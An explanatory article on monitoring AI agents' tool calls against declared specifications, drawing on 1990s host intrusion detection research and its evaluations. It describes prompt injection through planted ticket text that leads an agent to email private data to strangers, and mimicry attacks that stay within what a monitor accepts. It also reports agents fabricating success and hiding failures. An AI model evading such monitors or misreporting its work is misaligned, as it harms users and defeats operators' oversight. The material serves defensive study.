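# Monitoring AI Agents' Tool Calls Against Declared Specifications: What Host Intrusion Detection Teaches

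## Tool calls, system calls and the idea of a declared specification

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model pursues a task by choosing actions, reading the results and choosing again. The model acts through tools, which are functions that other software runs at its request, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. Each tool comes with a declaration of what it accepts and does. A monitor between the agent and its tools can therefore check each call against these declarations, or against stricter rules that the operator adds, and raise an alarm when a call breaks them. In the 1990s, computer security researchers took a similar approach when they built host intrusion detectors (programs that watch a single machine for signs of a break-in) that checked the behaviour of Unix programs against written specifications. In both settings, an alarm doesn't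 prove there was a break-in, so the monitor's value depends on how often its alarms are right and how often it fails to raise one when it should.

### The agent loop

The model only requests operations, which the application then runs. *How tool use works*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, describes this process as a loop. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with either ordinary text, which usually ends the run, or a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and a set of arguments. The application extracts the arguments, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

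*TraceAegis* (2025), which treats agent security as an anomaly detection problem, puts this in symbols. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁), where each *a* is an action, such as a tool call, and each *o* is the observation it returned. The agent is a function from this history to the next action. Anyone who can write to something the agent reads can put text into one of the *o*'s, and so has some influence over the next *a*. Monitors often record less than this full history. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, defines an agent's trace as a sequence of pairs of a tool name and its parameters, which leaves out the observations and the model's reasoning.

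What a monitor can do depends on where the tool runs. If the application executes the tool, its code receives each request before the tool runs and can refuse it. Model providers also run some tools, such as web search, on their own servers. Anthropic notes that these calls have usually finished by the time the application receives a record of them, so a monitor in the application can log them but can't stop them.

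### What a tool declaration contains

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which agents discover and call tools that servers offer. It is now common enough to serve as the standard case, with its main software kits downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The agent's side sends a `tools/list` request, the server replies with its tool declarations, and the agent then calls a tool by name with `tools/call`.

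Dang's illustration is a customer-service agent with three tools, `read_ticket`, `write_summary` and `send_email`. A declaration for the last of them might look like this in MCP's format:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email to a customer about a support ticket.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":      { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
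      "body":    { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The input schema is the part that a machine can check exactly, because it requires three text fields and allows no others. The description is prose that the model uses to decide when the tool fits the task. The annotations are optional risk labels. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four behavioural ones. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, `destructiveHint` one that may delete or overwrite, `idempotentHint` one that is safe to call twice with the same arguments, and `openWorldHint` one that deals with outside parties. Each default is the riskier value, so a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that makes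 changes, may delete or overwrite, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside parties.

All four are deliberately called hints. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol (2025) tells clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. The same post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which are enforced, and recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

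A declaration also leaves a lot out. The one in the example doesn't limit who may receive an email or how many the agent may send, and MCP has no standard field for the order in which tools should run. A monitor that checks such things needs a fuller specification. A specification is any statement, made before the run, of what a program, tool or agent may do. The operator can write one as a policy, which is a set of rules that allow or forbid particular calls. Alternatively, software can learn a profile, which is a model of normal behaviour, from recorded runs. A monitor of this type can report only deviations, which are actions that the specification or profile doesn't permit.

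### System calls and three ways of watching them

A Unix program likewise has to make a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to open a file, contact another machine or start another program. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel and lists several hundred, including `open`, `read`, `connect` and `execve`, which runs a program. Most programs make system calls through library functions, but a compromised program that bypasses the library still has to make them.

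Operating systems can log such activity in an audit trail, a record of security-relevant events that host detectors read. *Revealing Method for the Intrusion Detection System* (2010) points out that a successful attacker can often alter this record, so the detector has to process it before the attacker gets that far. An agent's tool-call log is better protected by default, because the application keeps it and the model can affect only what its tools reach. That advantage may disappear if the agent has a tool that runs arbitrary commands on the machine that holds the log.

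Sekar, Gupta and colleagues divided intrusion detection into three families in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* (2002). Their system monitored network traffic, but the division applies equally well to hosts.

Misuse detection looks for known attack patterns. It recognises those accurately but misses attacks for which nobody has written a pattern. Anomaly detection learns a profile of normal behaviour from a period without attacks and flags departures from it. It can therefore catch some new attacks, but programs often do legitimate things that they didn't do during training, and each of those can set off a false alarm. The best-known profiles on hosts consist of short sequences of system calls.

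Like anomaly detection, specification-based detection flags departures from a norm, but a person writes the norm. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) derives it from each program's function, the system's security policy and general security concepts. A written specification can cover legitimate behaviour that nobody has observed yet, which removes the main cause of false alarms in anomaly detection. However, detailed specifications take time to write, and Sekar and colleagues note that putting less effort into them means missing more attacks.

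All three approaches carry over to agents fairly easily. Scanning arguments for suspicious strings is misuse detection, comparing tool calls with a profile of past ones is anomaly detection, and checking calls against declarations or policies is specification-based detection. MCP makes the last approach easier to set up, because tool providers already publish declarations that can serve as part of the monitor's specification. But these declarations are written to help a model pick tools, and it is unclear whether they are useful for catching attacks.

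### How far the analogy holds

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, write that tools are to agents roughly what system calls are to programs. In both cases, an agent or program that the operator can't fully trust affects the world through a narrow interface of named requests with arguments, and other software can log or refuse each request. Dang concludes that the tool-call boundary is the natural place to put a defence.

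Programs and agents differ first in where their behaviour comes from. A program's code is fixed before it runs. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) describe the classical program as a deterministic sequence of instructions that an analyst can work out completely from the binary, whereas an agent decides its steps as it goes and can behave differently on identical inputs. An agent's loop is also fixed code, but analysing it would establish only that any tool may follow any other. The text of the operator's instructions, the user's request and the tickets determines the actual sequence.

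This contrast is slightly overstated. A Unix shell also acts on text it reads, and nobody can usefully predict its system calls from its binary. Host detectors worked best on programs with narrow jobs, and an agent that only answers support tickets may be closer to those programs than to a shell. Attacks on agents do differ, though. To take over a mail server, an attacker typically has to exploit a bug that makes the program do something its author never intended. An agent's job is to follow instructions in text, so an attacker only needs to get it to follow the wrong ones.

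Linux offers every program the same slowly changing set of calls, while Sharma and Shah note that an agent's tools can appear, change or vanish at run time. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) overstates a second difference when it says that a system call such as `read` is fully predictable, whereas a tool call may return something different each time, finish much later, or do something irreversible like sending an email. Two successive reads of a file usually return different bytes, because the kernel moves the position forward, and Unix programs have sent email for decades, which is just as irreversible. A firmer difference is that one `send_email` call is a complete act that a person can understand, while the same act on a host is a long run of opens, writes and connects.

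Tool calls also lead to system calls, because a tool is a program. A single tool call can start scripts and further programs that make thousands of system calls. *Agent-Warden* (2026) observes that this activity may never appear in the application's own trace, so a monitor of tool calls records the request and the reply but can miss everything in between.

### Three failures, and which side is wrong

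A monitor compares two things, a call and a specification, and either can be at fault.

An outsider can subvert an agent, usually by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as a support ticket. The agent can follow these instructions because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from an attacker's. The resulting call is wrong even though the tool's declaration is accurate. For example, the agent uses `send_email` as declared but sends an email it should not have sent.

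A misbehaving agent also makes wrong calls, but there is no attacker and no planted text for a filter to find. According to Steinder and Franke, capable agents under pressure may fabricate success, suppress evidence of failure, or act covertly to avoid abandoning a task. The customer-service agent might email a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. A monitor generally can't distinguish a misbehaving agent from a subverted one by the calls alone, but the operator needs to know which it is because the remedies differ.

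The remaining failure reverses the fault. The agent makes a reasonable call, and the tool does something other than it declares. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, illustrate it with a weather tool whose code also stores the city the user asked about, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. They define the inconsistency formally as

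(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim),

where Φ stands for what the tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, each as claimed and as actual. In words, the tool does a different job from the one it describes, or has effects that it doesn't disclose. The cause can be malice or just stale documentation. (How accurate declarations are in general is something that surveys have measured.)

A monitor that checks calls against declarations cannot detect this failure, because the model receives only the tool's description, not its code, and the monitor checks the call against that same description. Someone has to compare the declaration with the tool's code, or use host monitoring in its original role to compare it with the system calls the tool makes when it runs.

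### Three calls by one agent

Suppose the customer-service agent normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email, in that order.

In one run, the agent calls `send_email` with a list of two addresses in the `to` field and no body. Any validator will catch this because it breaks the schema, but it is weak evidence of an attack. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to validate inputs and recommends returning such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry, which suggests that honest mistakes are routine. An attacker also has good reason to want a well-formed email. A more interesting case is a call with an extra `bcc` field that copies in a stranger. The schema above forbids this only because it includes the line `"additionalProperties": false`; JSON Schema allows undeclared fields by default.

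In another run, an example from Dang, a planted instruction makes the agent go straight from `read_ticket` to `send_email`, with an outsider as the recipient. Each call passes its schema, so only a monitor that requires a summary between the two calls will flag the run. That monitor must keep its own record of the run, because MCP dropped protocol-level sessions in July 2026 and each request is now handled independently. It will also flag runs where the agent skips the summary for an innocent reason, such as when the customer only asked for the opening hours.

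Suppose the planted text is subtler, and the ticket asks the agent to send the full case history to the customer's "new address". The agent reads the ticket, writes a summary that includes the customer's phone number and past orders, and emails it. The calls have the right types and order, but private data has gone to a stranger. The harm depends on whose address it is, which none of the three declarations specifies. This is a mimicry attack, one whose observable actions all fall within what the monitor accepts as normal. A stricter policy could require the recipient to match the address on the account, which would stop this email but also hold up every customer who really has a new address.

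Model Context Protocol borrows the programmer Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Three ordinary tools can supply all three without any one of them looking dangerous, and one tool's declaration cannot show what the others make possible.

### Four measures

Tests of monitors mostly report some of the following rates.

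| Measure | Share of… | …that |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | attacks | the monitor flags |
| False positive rate | harmless events (calls, runs or sessions) | the monitor flags |
| Attack success rate | attempted attacks | reach their goal with the defence in place |
| Benign task failure rate | harmless tasks | fail because the monitor blocked a call they needed |

The attack success rate depends on the model as well as the monitor, so it can't be calculated from the detection rate alone. In an invented example, a tester plants instructions in 100 tickets. The model ignores 60 of them and attempts the attacker's email in the other 40 runs, and the monitor blocks 30 of those emails. The attack success rate is 10%. The detection rate is 75% if the tester counts only the runs in which the agent attempted the email, and 30% if every planted ticket counts as an attack. If a different model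 ignores 92 of the tickets and the monitor blocks six of the remaining eight emails, the attack success rate drops to 2%, although the monitor still blocks 75% of attempts. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the same agent with no monitor. If the monitor raises alarms but never blocks, the detection rate and the attack success rate can both be 100%.

A monitor's false positive rate depends on whether it is measured per call or per run. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, and false alarms are independent across calls, then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of harmless 20-call runs contain at least one false alarm. Older work often reports false alarms per day, and readers can convert that count to a false positive rate only if they know how much harmless activity the day contained.

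The benign task failure rate can be well below the share of runs with a false alarm, because an agent whose call the monitor refuses may find another permitted way to finish. To measure the rate properly, a tester also has to run the same tasks without the monitor, since agents fail many harmless tasks even then.

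## Tests of written specifications for Unix programs

Researchers first tried written specifications on the programs that attackers most wanted to subvert. *Automated detection of vulnerabilities in privileged programs by execution monitoring* (Ko, Fink and Levitt, 1994) proposed a monitor for privileged programs, which run with more rights than the person who starts them. The typical case is a setuid root program, which runs as root no matter who starts it. Root is the administrator account and can read or change anything on the machine. The `passwd` program has to run this way because users who change their own password need to alter a file that they can't otherwise write to. A bug in such a program can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

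These bugs are often subtle and hard to find, as Ko points out, and a misuse detector is no help until somebody has found them. But Ko, Fink and Levitt observed that a privileged program's intended behavior is limited and harmless, even if its errors let an attacker do almost anything with it. A fairly short list of intended operations might therefore exclude most of what an attacker wants to do, without anyone having to find the bug first.

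### From a program's purpose to an alarm

*Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in a Distributed System* (Ko, 1996) describes this approach in full, and Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt published a shorter account in 1997. To write a specification, Ko listed the operations a program needs for its job and the orders in which they may occur. Some specifications also cover how the program must coordinate with other running programs, and race conditions, in which another process changes something after the program checks it but before the program uses it.

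Each of Ko's specifications is a grammar that determines which sequences of operations are valid runs of a program, just as an ordinary grammar determines which strings of words are sentences. The grammars can take parameters, and one grammar can describe the interleaved operations of several processes.

The monitor ran on Solaris, a version of Unix from Sun Microsystems, and read the Solaris audit trail. A preprocessor labelled each audit record with the program that the process was running, which it worked out by following the system calls that create processes (`fork`) and start programs (`exec`). Whenever a program with a specification began to run, a dispatcher started an analyser and passed it that program's records. The analyser parsed these records as they arrived and reported a violation when one didn't fit the grammar. Ko identified programs by the number of the underlying file,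 because an attacker can easily give a setuid program a second name.

Ko wrote specifications for about 15 programs, some setuid root programs and the rest servers that root normally runs. The tests used three attacks on known vulnerabilities. Solaris 2.4 had fixed two of these, so Ko reinstalled old versions of `rdist`, which copies files between machines, and of the mail program `sendmail`. The first attack made `rdist` change the owner of a file it hadn't created and the permissions of another. The second made `sendmail` create a copy of the command shell that anybody could run as root, and the third made the mail delivery program `binmail` overwrite the file that holds the encrypted passwords. The monitor caught all three within roughly 0.15 seconds. In a fourth test, Ko edited the password file in one window while changing a password in another, and the monitor flagged a breach of the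 rule that only one program may modify the file at a time.

The tests are more a demonstration than a measurement, because Ko already knew the three attacks and describes them in an early chapter. Ko writes that the specifications for setuid root programs could catch every attack on those programs known at the time, but that nobody can guarantee they would catch attacks not yet known. The tests consisted only of violations, so they give no false positive rate.

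Ko could not adequately specify some programs. A useful rule for `passwd` would let it change only the entry of the user who started it. Ko couldn't enforce this rule, because a Solaris audit record shows that a program opened a file for writing but not what it wrote. A monitor of tool calls can usually check what is written, because the call's arguments include it. The `login` program checks a password and starts a shell, but its system calls look the same whether or not it checked the password correctly. Ko also could not specify command interpreters by listing their system calls and files, because what they should do depends on what the user types.

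### One specification in plain words

*On Preventing Intrusions by Process Behavior Monitoring* (Sekar, Bowen and Segal, 1999) includes a short specification for the finger daemon, `fingerd`, a server that answers questions from other machines about a computer's users. The Internet worm of 1988 broke into machines through a buffer overflow in `fingerd`. A buffer overflow occurs when a program copies input into a fixed space without checking its length. Input that is too long for the space overwrites the memory next to it and can end up running as code.

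The first rule lets the daemon open the list of logged-in users (`/etc/utmp`), the list of accounts (`/etc/passwd`) and anything in its own directory, but only for reading. If it tries to open another file, or to open one of these for writing, the call fails with an "access denied" error and the daemon keeps running. The monitor finds the file's true location before comparing names, so an attacker can't get past the rule with a symbolic link (a file name that points to a different file).

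Under the second rule, the daemon may not start a program, connect to another machine, create a file or directory, or change a file's owner or permissions. If it tries, the monitor ends the process before the call takes effect.

Together, the two rules stop the usual buffer overflow attack, which uses the overflow to start a shell, even though neither rule mentions buffer overflows. They would also stop many attacks that use some other bug to start a shell. They would still let a subverted daemon read all of `/etc/passwd`, because the daemon has to look up accounts.

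The specification fits only one version of the program. The GNU finger daemon looks up users itself, but the version in BSD, another family of Unix systems, starts a separate program to do it. The rule against starting programs would make every query to the BSD daemon fail. For a daemon of that kind, Sekar and colleagues give a looser rule:

```
execve(f) | f != "/usr/ucb/finger" -> exit(-1)
```

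The rule ends the daemon if it tries to run any program except `finger`. So two programs that do the same job for their users can need different specifications, and whoever writes them has to know how each program works inside.

### Patterns over sequences of calls

Sekar and Uppuluri (1999), in *Synthesizing Fast Intrusion Prevention/Detection Systems from High-Level Specifications*, developed this notation into a language for longer patterns. Each rule pairs a pattern with a reaction, and most patterns describe what the program must not do. The patterns are regular expressions, a standard notation for sets of sequences, extended to test the arguments of calls. A rule's writer can specify that one call follows another, that either of two calls occurs, that a call repeats, that some call does not occur in between, or that the whole sequence happens within a given time.

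Patterns can also contain variables. If a variable appears twice in a pattern, it must have the same value both times, so *e*₁(*x*); *e*₂(*x*) matches *e*₁(*a*) followed by *e*₂(*a*) but not *e*₁(*a*) followed by *e*₂(*b*). With variables, an author can describe a program that opens a file and closes that same file without reading or writing it. An equivalent rule for an agent would require the address in `send_email` to be the one that an earlier call returned.

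Ko's monitor read a log, so it could only report what had already happened. Sekar and Uppuluri's monitor intercepts each system call inside the kernel, before and after it runs, so it can prevent harm by making the call fail, ending the process or switching to a stricter specification. Sekar, Bowen and Segal also sketch a reaction in which the monitor moves a subverted process into a decoy file system and slows it down, so that the attacker wastes time on an attack that seems to be working.

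Checking every call against every pattern could have been too slow. The quickest method is to compile the patterns into a deterministic automaton, a machine that moves from one state to exactly one next state at each call. But for patterns of total size *N* with variables that can take *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ different values, such a machine may need

2^(*N* · *n*₁ · … · *n*ₖ)

states. A single 32-bit variable has about four billion possible values, which makes this hopeless. Sekar and Uppuluri's compiler keeps the values outside the automaton and, where a pattern has to remember one, runs several copies of the automaton side by side. This brings the worst case down to the order of 2^*N* states. In tests with FTP, telnet and web servers, the number of states grew roughly in line with the size of the specification, and fewer than five copies were ever active at once. Matching added about 1 to 2% to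 the running time. Intercepting the calls cost more, between 2 and 30% of processor time depending on the program, but that cost doesn't grow with the number of rules. A machine could therefore afford a detailed specification, and the remaining expense was the labour of writing one.

Their main example is a specification for an FTP server, which lets users fetch and store files remotely. They wrote rules from the manual page and their knowledge of Unix, then narrowed them using traces of the server's system calls. One rule is that the server must not open the password file before it has asked which machine is connecting. Another is that it must permanently give up root's privileges before it starts any other program. The first rule uses one recognisable call, `getpeername`, as a stand-in for the server's check of the client, because the exact steps of that check vary between installations.

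Sekar and Uppuluri note that this specification addresses most known FTP vulnerabilities, although they paid no particular attention to these when they wrote it. They base this claim on reading the rules, since their experiments measured only speed and size. Bowen, Segal and Sekar (2001) made a similar but broader estimate in *Survivable Active Networks*. They sorted 96 Unix security advisories from 1993 to 1998 by the kind of flaw and judged, without running the attacks, whether their system-call monitor or its companion for network traffic would detect them. They expected to detect most attacks for the kinds of flaw in 63 of the advisories, and some attacks for those in another 17, which involve weak authentication and bad configuration. The last 16 gave too little information to judge.

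### The 1999 evaluations

In the late 1990s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for a series of evaluations in which outsiders supplied the attacks. Two of the 1999 tests involved the system-call monitor. The Air Force Research Laboratory ran the online test, attacking live programs that the monitor was defending, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory supplied recorded data for the offline test. Uppuluri and Sekar (2001), in *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection*, conclude from the two tests that a modest effort is enough to build a detector that catches known and unknown attacks with very few false positives. The details in the technical report by Bowen and colleagues support a weaker conclusion.

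In the online test, the team had to defend the standard telnet and FTP servers and GlobalView, a program the laboratory had written for the test and filled with vulnerabilities. The team received GlobalView's source code and a manual about a week in advance. The laboratory told the team to switch off the monitor's reactions so that it would only report attacks. The monitor reported every attack and raised no false alarms during normal use.

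The attacks were easy, though. The attackers used GlobalView's stack overflows only to start a root shell, which almost any specification for that program would forbid. They logged in legitimately through the telnet server, without attacking it, and then exploited another program. The monitor detected this because it applied the telnet rules to everything started from that session. The attackers also used an overflow against the FTP server to get a root shell. Bowen and colleagues say that this perfect performance is not strong evidence, that harder attacks would probably have evaded detection in some cases, and that they don't know how thoroughly the normal use tested the monitor for false positives. They also don't report the number of attacks.

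The offline test is more informative. Lincoln Laboratory had recorded the audit trail of a Solaris machine over ten days of simulated work with attacks mixed in. The team took their existing specifications for FTP, telnet and web servers, and a generic one for other programs, and adapted them to setuid programs on Solaris. They added rules for the simulated site's policies and corrected the specifications against separate training data. They then ran the specifications on the test data, and only afterwards wrote additional rules for the attacks that had been missed.

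| Attack | Types | Instances | Caught at first | Caught with attack-specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows in setuid programs | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misuse of anonymous FTP | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Copying files from a secret directory | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Guessing passwords over telnet | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tunnel to an outside web server | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Login to a guest account | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
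| Total | 11 | 30 | 21 | 30 |

Bowen and colleagues report an initial detection rate of 82% of instances in their table and 80% in their conclusions, but their own counts don't support either number. The monitor initially missed seven tunnel connections and two guest logins, so it detected 21 of 30 instances, or 70%. The 82% seems to be the share of attack types detected, 9 of 11. The eventual 100% comes from rules the team wrote after seeing which attacks the first set had missed, so it only shows that their language can describe those attacks.

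The initial 70% is the relevant figure for unknown attacks, because the team had written no signatures for those exploits. The best example is an overflow in `ps`, a program that lists running processes. The evaluation's organisers considered this attack very stealthy because it used an unusual kind of overflow and changed file permissions, whereas most attacks would start a shell. The monitor still detected it, because the generic specification allowed setuid programs to change permissions on only a few files, and these weren't among them.

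Other detections depended more on prior knowledge. The generic specification flagged unusually long arguments to setuid programs, a rule that someone who hadn't heard of buffer overflows is unlikely to think of. The monitor caught the four thefts from the secret directory because Lincoln Laboratory had published a policy that files mustn't leave it, and the team had copied that policy into the specification. This is a good way to write a specification, but the result then depends on someone having stated the right policy beforehand.

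There were no false positives in the ten days. Bowen and colleagues had already used training data from the same simulation to remove most of them, and they warn that more sophisticated attacks would prevent a perfect score. They don't say how many harmless runs or sessions the test data contained, so the false positive rate is unknown.

### Loose rules, tight rules and labour

In the tunnel attack, the clearest example of the difficulty, a user installed a program that regularly connected to an outside server and sent it confidential information. The user was allowed to schedule programs and to connect to outside machines, for example to download news or stock prices, so a specification of legitimate behaviour missed the attack every time. To catch it, the team added a rule that scheduled programs may not connect to outside networks. The rule raised no false alarms, apparently because no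 simulated user had a legitimate reason to do this. It would raise one every day on a machine where someone had scheduled a morning download of stock prices.

The team ran into a similar problem with race conditions. Their defence made the vulnerable steps of a program safe, but it didn't distinguish between attackers and ordinary users triggering those steps. A monitor that silently repairs the problem doesn't need that distinction, but one that has to report attacks would raise an alarm at every normal use. The team made the rule more complicated to separate the two cases, but the laboratory never tried a race condition attack.

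Sites also differ in what they consider legitimate. Ko mentions web servers, which normally send any file a browser requests within the areas open to them, although a particular administrator may want to allow much less. A specification that suits one site is therefore too loose for another, and the stricter version would break the first site's service.

The clearest labour figure is for GlobalView. The team, which had designed the language, spent the whole week on one program and wrote about 30 rules for it. They found afterwards that a few hours would have been enough, because the rule that caught the attack was simple and obvious early on. But they could only know that this rule was sufficient after seeing the attack, and they had spent the rest of the week guarding against other possible attacks, which did not occur.

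Reusing rules reduces the work of writing specifications. For GlobalView and the two servers, the team started with the same generic rules, which forbid dozens of calls that such programs rarely need. *Specification-based Techniques* likewise describes ready-made lists of valid operations for mail, printing, FTP and web servers, each of which applies automatically when its program runs. Reuse saves less work when a specification moves to a different system. When Bowen and colleagues moved theirs from live monitoring on Linux to Solaris audit logs, they had to revise the lists of files and delete the rules about symbolic links and race conditions, because the logs didn't contain the information those rules needed. Ko also had to translate each grammar into a working analyser by hand, a step that Sekar and Uppuluri's compiler later automated.

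"Modest effort" is a fair description when experts handle a few standard servers. It is much less certain for an ordinary administrator at a site with hundreds of programs, which none of these tests tried. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge in their 2002 paper on network traffic that specification-based methods detect novel attacks less well than anomaly detection does, especially network probing and denial of service. This is partly because the monitor watches programs' system calls, and an attack that crashes the kernel with a malformed packet may involve no unusual ones. The team left such attacks to their network monitor.

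### What the DARPA data can show

The DARPA evaluations had a great advantage over earlier tests because the people who wrote the specifications didn't choose the attacks. The offline recordings also let different teams test their detectors on the same events. But the answer key, Lincoln Laboratory's list of 28 attack instances in the audit data, was imperfect. Bowen and colleagues found that the files for two of them were corrupt and that one had left no visible trace in the log. They also counted five more tunnel connections that weren't on the list.

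Participants also disagreed with the organisers about what counted as an attack. In 1999 Lincoln Laboratory, without telling the participants, began to treat contact with only three ports or machines within a short time as a hostile scan. Bowen and colleagues' network monitor missed some of these scans, so the team lowered the monitor's thresholds and reported the improved results. The team also doubted that the web tunnel should count as an attack, since a legitimate user could have done the same things. A detection rate on this data therefore partly measures how well a team guessed the organisers' definitions.

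Bowen and colleagues complain that most of the recorded attacks were too simple to test their monitor properly. They suggest that evaluators should exploit each vulnerability in increasingly stealthy ways until the detector fails. The main text of their report says that the online attacks didn't stress the monitor at all, but an addendum describes them as stealthier and more demanding than the recorded ones. Either way, nobody in these tests tried hard to keep an attack within the specification.

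The best-known criticism of the data concerns its network traffic. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection*, compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university server. They found simulation artefacts that could let a network anomaly detector detect attacks for the wrong reasons and with unrealistically few false alarms. When they mixed real traffic into the data, the detectors they tested caught fewer attacks overall.

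This criticism only partly applies to the host results. The system calls in the audit trail came from real programs on a real Solaris machine, and the `ps` exploit changed a file's permissions as it would have anywhere. A written rule against that change doesn't depend on quirks in the surrounding traffic, so the detections look fairly reliable. The absence of false positives is much less reliable, because the programs' work came from simulated users, who probably did fewer odd but legitimate things than real people would. The team had also corrected its rules on training data from those same simulated users, so the specifications already allowed for much of the harmless variety in the test.

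## Tests of learned and automatically derived models of system calls

Researchers tried two ways to generate specifications automatically instead of having experts write them by hand. The first learns a profile by recording a program's system calls during normal use, then treats anything new as suspicious. The second analyses the program's code to work out every order in which the calls could occur. Code analysis avoids the false alarms that learned profiles tend to raise, but the model usually also accepts some sequences that no real run could produce.

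### Sliding a window over a trace

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) looked for a simple way to distinguish a program's normal runs from abnormal ones, inspired by how the immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. A complete run of a large program probably never repeats exactly, but they found that the order of its system calls over short distances is very consistent. They ignored the calls' arguments and timing to test how well the simplest definition of normal behaviour would work.

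Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, describe the version that most later researchers used. The monitor slides a window of fixed length *k* along a normal run, one call at a time, and stores every different sequence that appears in it. Their example uses *k* = 3 and this run, where `mmap` maps a file into memory:

```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap
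```

The window has five positions. The last contains the same three calls as the first, so the profile has four sequences:

```
open  read  mmap
read  mmap  mmap
mmap  mmap  open
mmap  open  read
```

Suppose a new run differs only in its sixth call, which is `mmap` instead of `read`. The first three windows match the profile. The last two, `mmap, open, mmap` and `open, mmap, mmap`, are new, so 40% of the windows are mismatches. One unusual call can cause up to *k* mismatches because it appears in up to *k* windows.

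This percentage isn't much use for a server that runs for weeks, because a short attack barely changes it. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore also measured how far each new sequence is from the profile. The Hamming distance *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of positions in which sequences *i* and *j* differ, and

*d*_min(*i*) = min { *d*(*i*, *j*) : *j* is in the profile }.

Each of the two new sequences differs from some stored sequence in only one position, so *d*_min is 1 for both. A run's score is its largest *d*_min divided by *k*, which is 1/3 here. If every sequence in the run matches a stored one, the score is 0.

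### Five attacks on three programs

The 1998 experiments tested three programs (`sendmail`, the print program `lpr` and the FTP server `wu.ftpd`) with a window of ten system calls. To build the `sendmail` profile, Hofmeyr and colleagues sent 112 artificial messages that varied in features such as length, content and destination. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only 1,318 different sequences of ten. `sendmail` used 53 different calls, which could form about 10¹⁷ such sequences. The profile's small size matters because a profile that contained most of the possible sequences would accept almost any attack.

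They then ran five successful attacks:

| Attack | Program | Mismatched windows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow through the system log | `sendmail` | 17–30% | 0.7 |
| Appending a message to a protected file | `sendmail` | 25% | 0.6 |
| Changing a file through the "decode" mail alias | `sendmail` | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
| Overwriting a file through the print queue | `lpr` | 9% | 0.5 |
| Running commands as root through a configuration error | `wu.ftpd` | 38% | 0.7 |

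The profile detected all five attacks, although the decode attack produced a much weaker signal than the others and went undetected with windows shorter than six system calls. Lengthening the window beyond six made little difference. The profile also detected two attacks that failed because `sendmail` had been patched, and loops in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other forever.

These tests counted any score above 0 as a detection, which is a very sensitive setting. It caused no false alarms here because the researchers had put every normal variation they tried into the profile. The tests therefore show that these attacks look unusual, but they can't measure how often harmless runs do too.

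### False alarms in live use

Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded real use of the printing program `lpr` at two universities. They traced it on 77 machines at MIT for two weeks, which gave 2,766 print jobs, and on one machine at the University of New Mexico for 13 weeks, which gave 1,234.

The live profiles contained 876 sequences at MIT and 569 at New Mexico. The artificial profile of the same program contained only 198, so it can't have covered even a quarter of what happened at MIT. With a window of six, the two sites' profiles shared only 141 sequences, which was 29% of MIT's profile and 40% of New Mexico's. Such a profile describes a program at one site, and using it at another would probably cause many false alarms. Both profiles still detected the print queue attack, with nearly the same unfamiliar sequences.

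For the false positive test, the researchers built a profile from 700 randomly chosen MIT jobs, checked the remaining 2,066 against it, and repeated this 100 times. A sequence raised an alarm only if it differed from every stored one in at least four of its ten positions. They got about one false alarm per 100 print jobs, or two a day across the 77 machines. Doubling the training set to 1,400 jobs halved this to one a day. When they trained on the first 700 jobs in chronological order, as a real monitor would, they got six false alarms in total.

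The false alarms that Hofmeyr and colleagues investigated had identifiable causes: a machine lacked the file through which `lpr` contacts the print server, a large job filled the disk, a user printed through a symbolic link, and another printed from a separately administered machine with a very different configuration. They argue that the missing file and the full disk shouldn't count as false positives, since an administrator would want to know about them. That is fair if the monitor's job is to report anything wrong with the machine. But these alarms were false as evidence of a break-in, and somebody would have had to investigate each one to find that out.

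One false alarm per 100 jobs is encouraging for such a simple method, but the researchers set the alarm threshold at the level needed to catch the print queue attack, the only attack on `lpr` they had. An operator can't do this for unknown attacks. On `sendmail`, the same threshold would have missed the weaker runs of the decode attack, which scored 0.2, so the low false positive rate and the detection of all five attacks come from different thresholds. The researchers themselves call the live results tentative.

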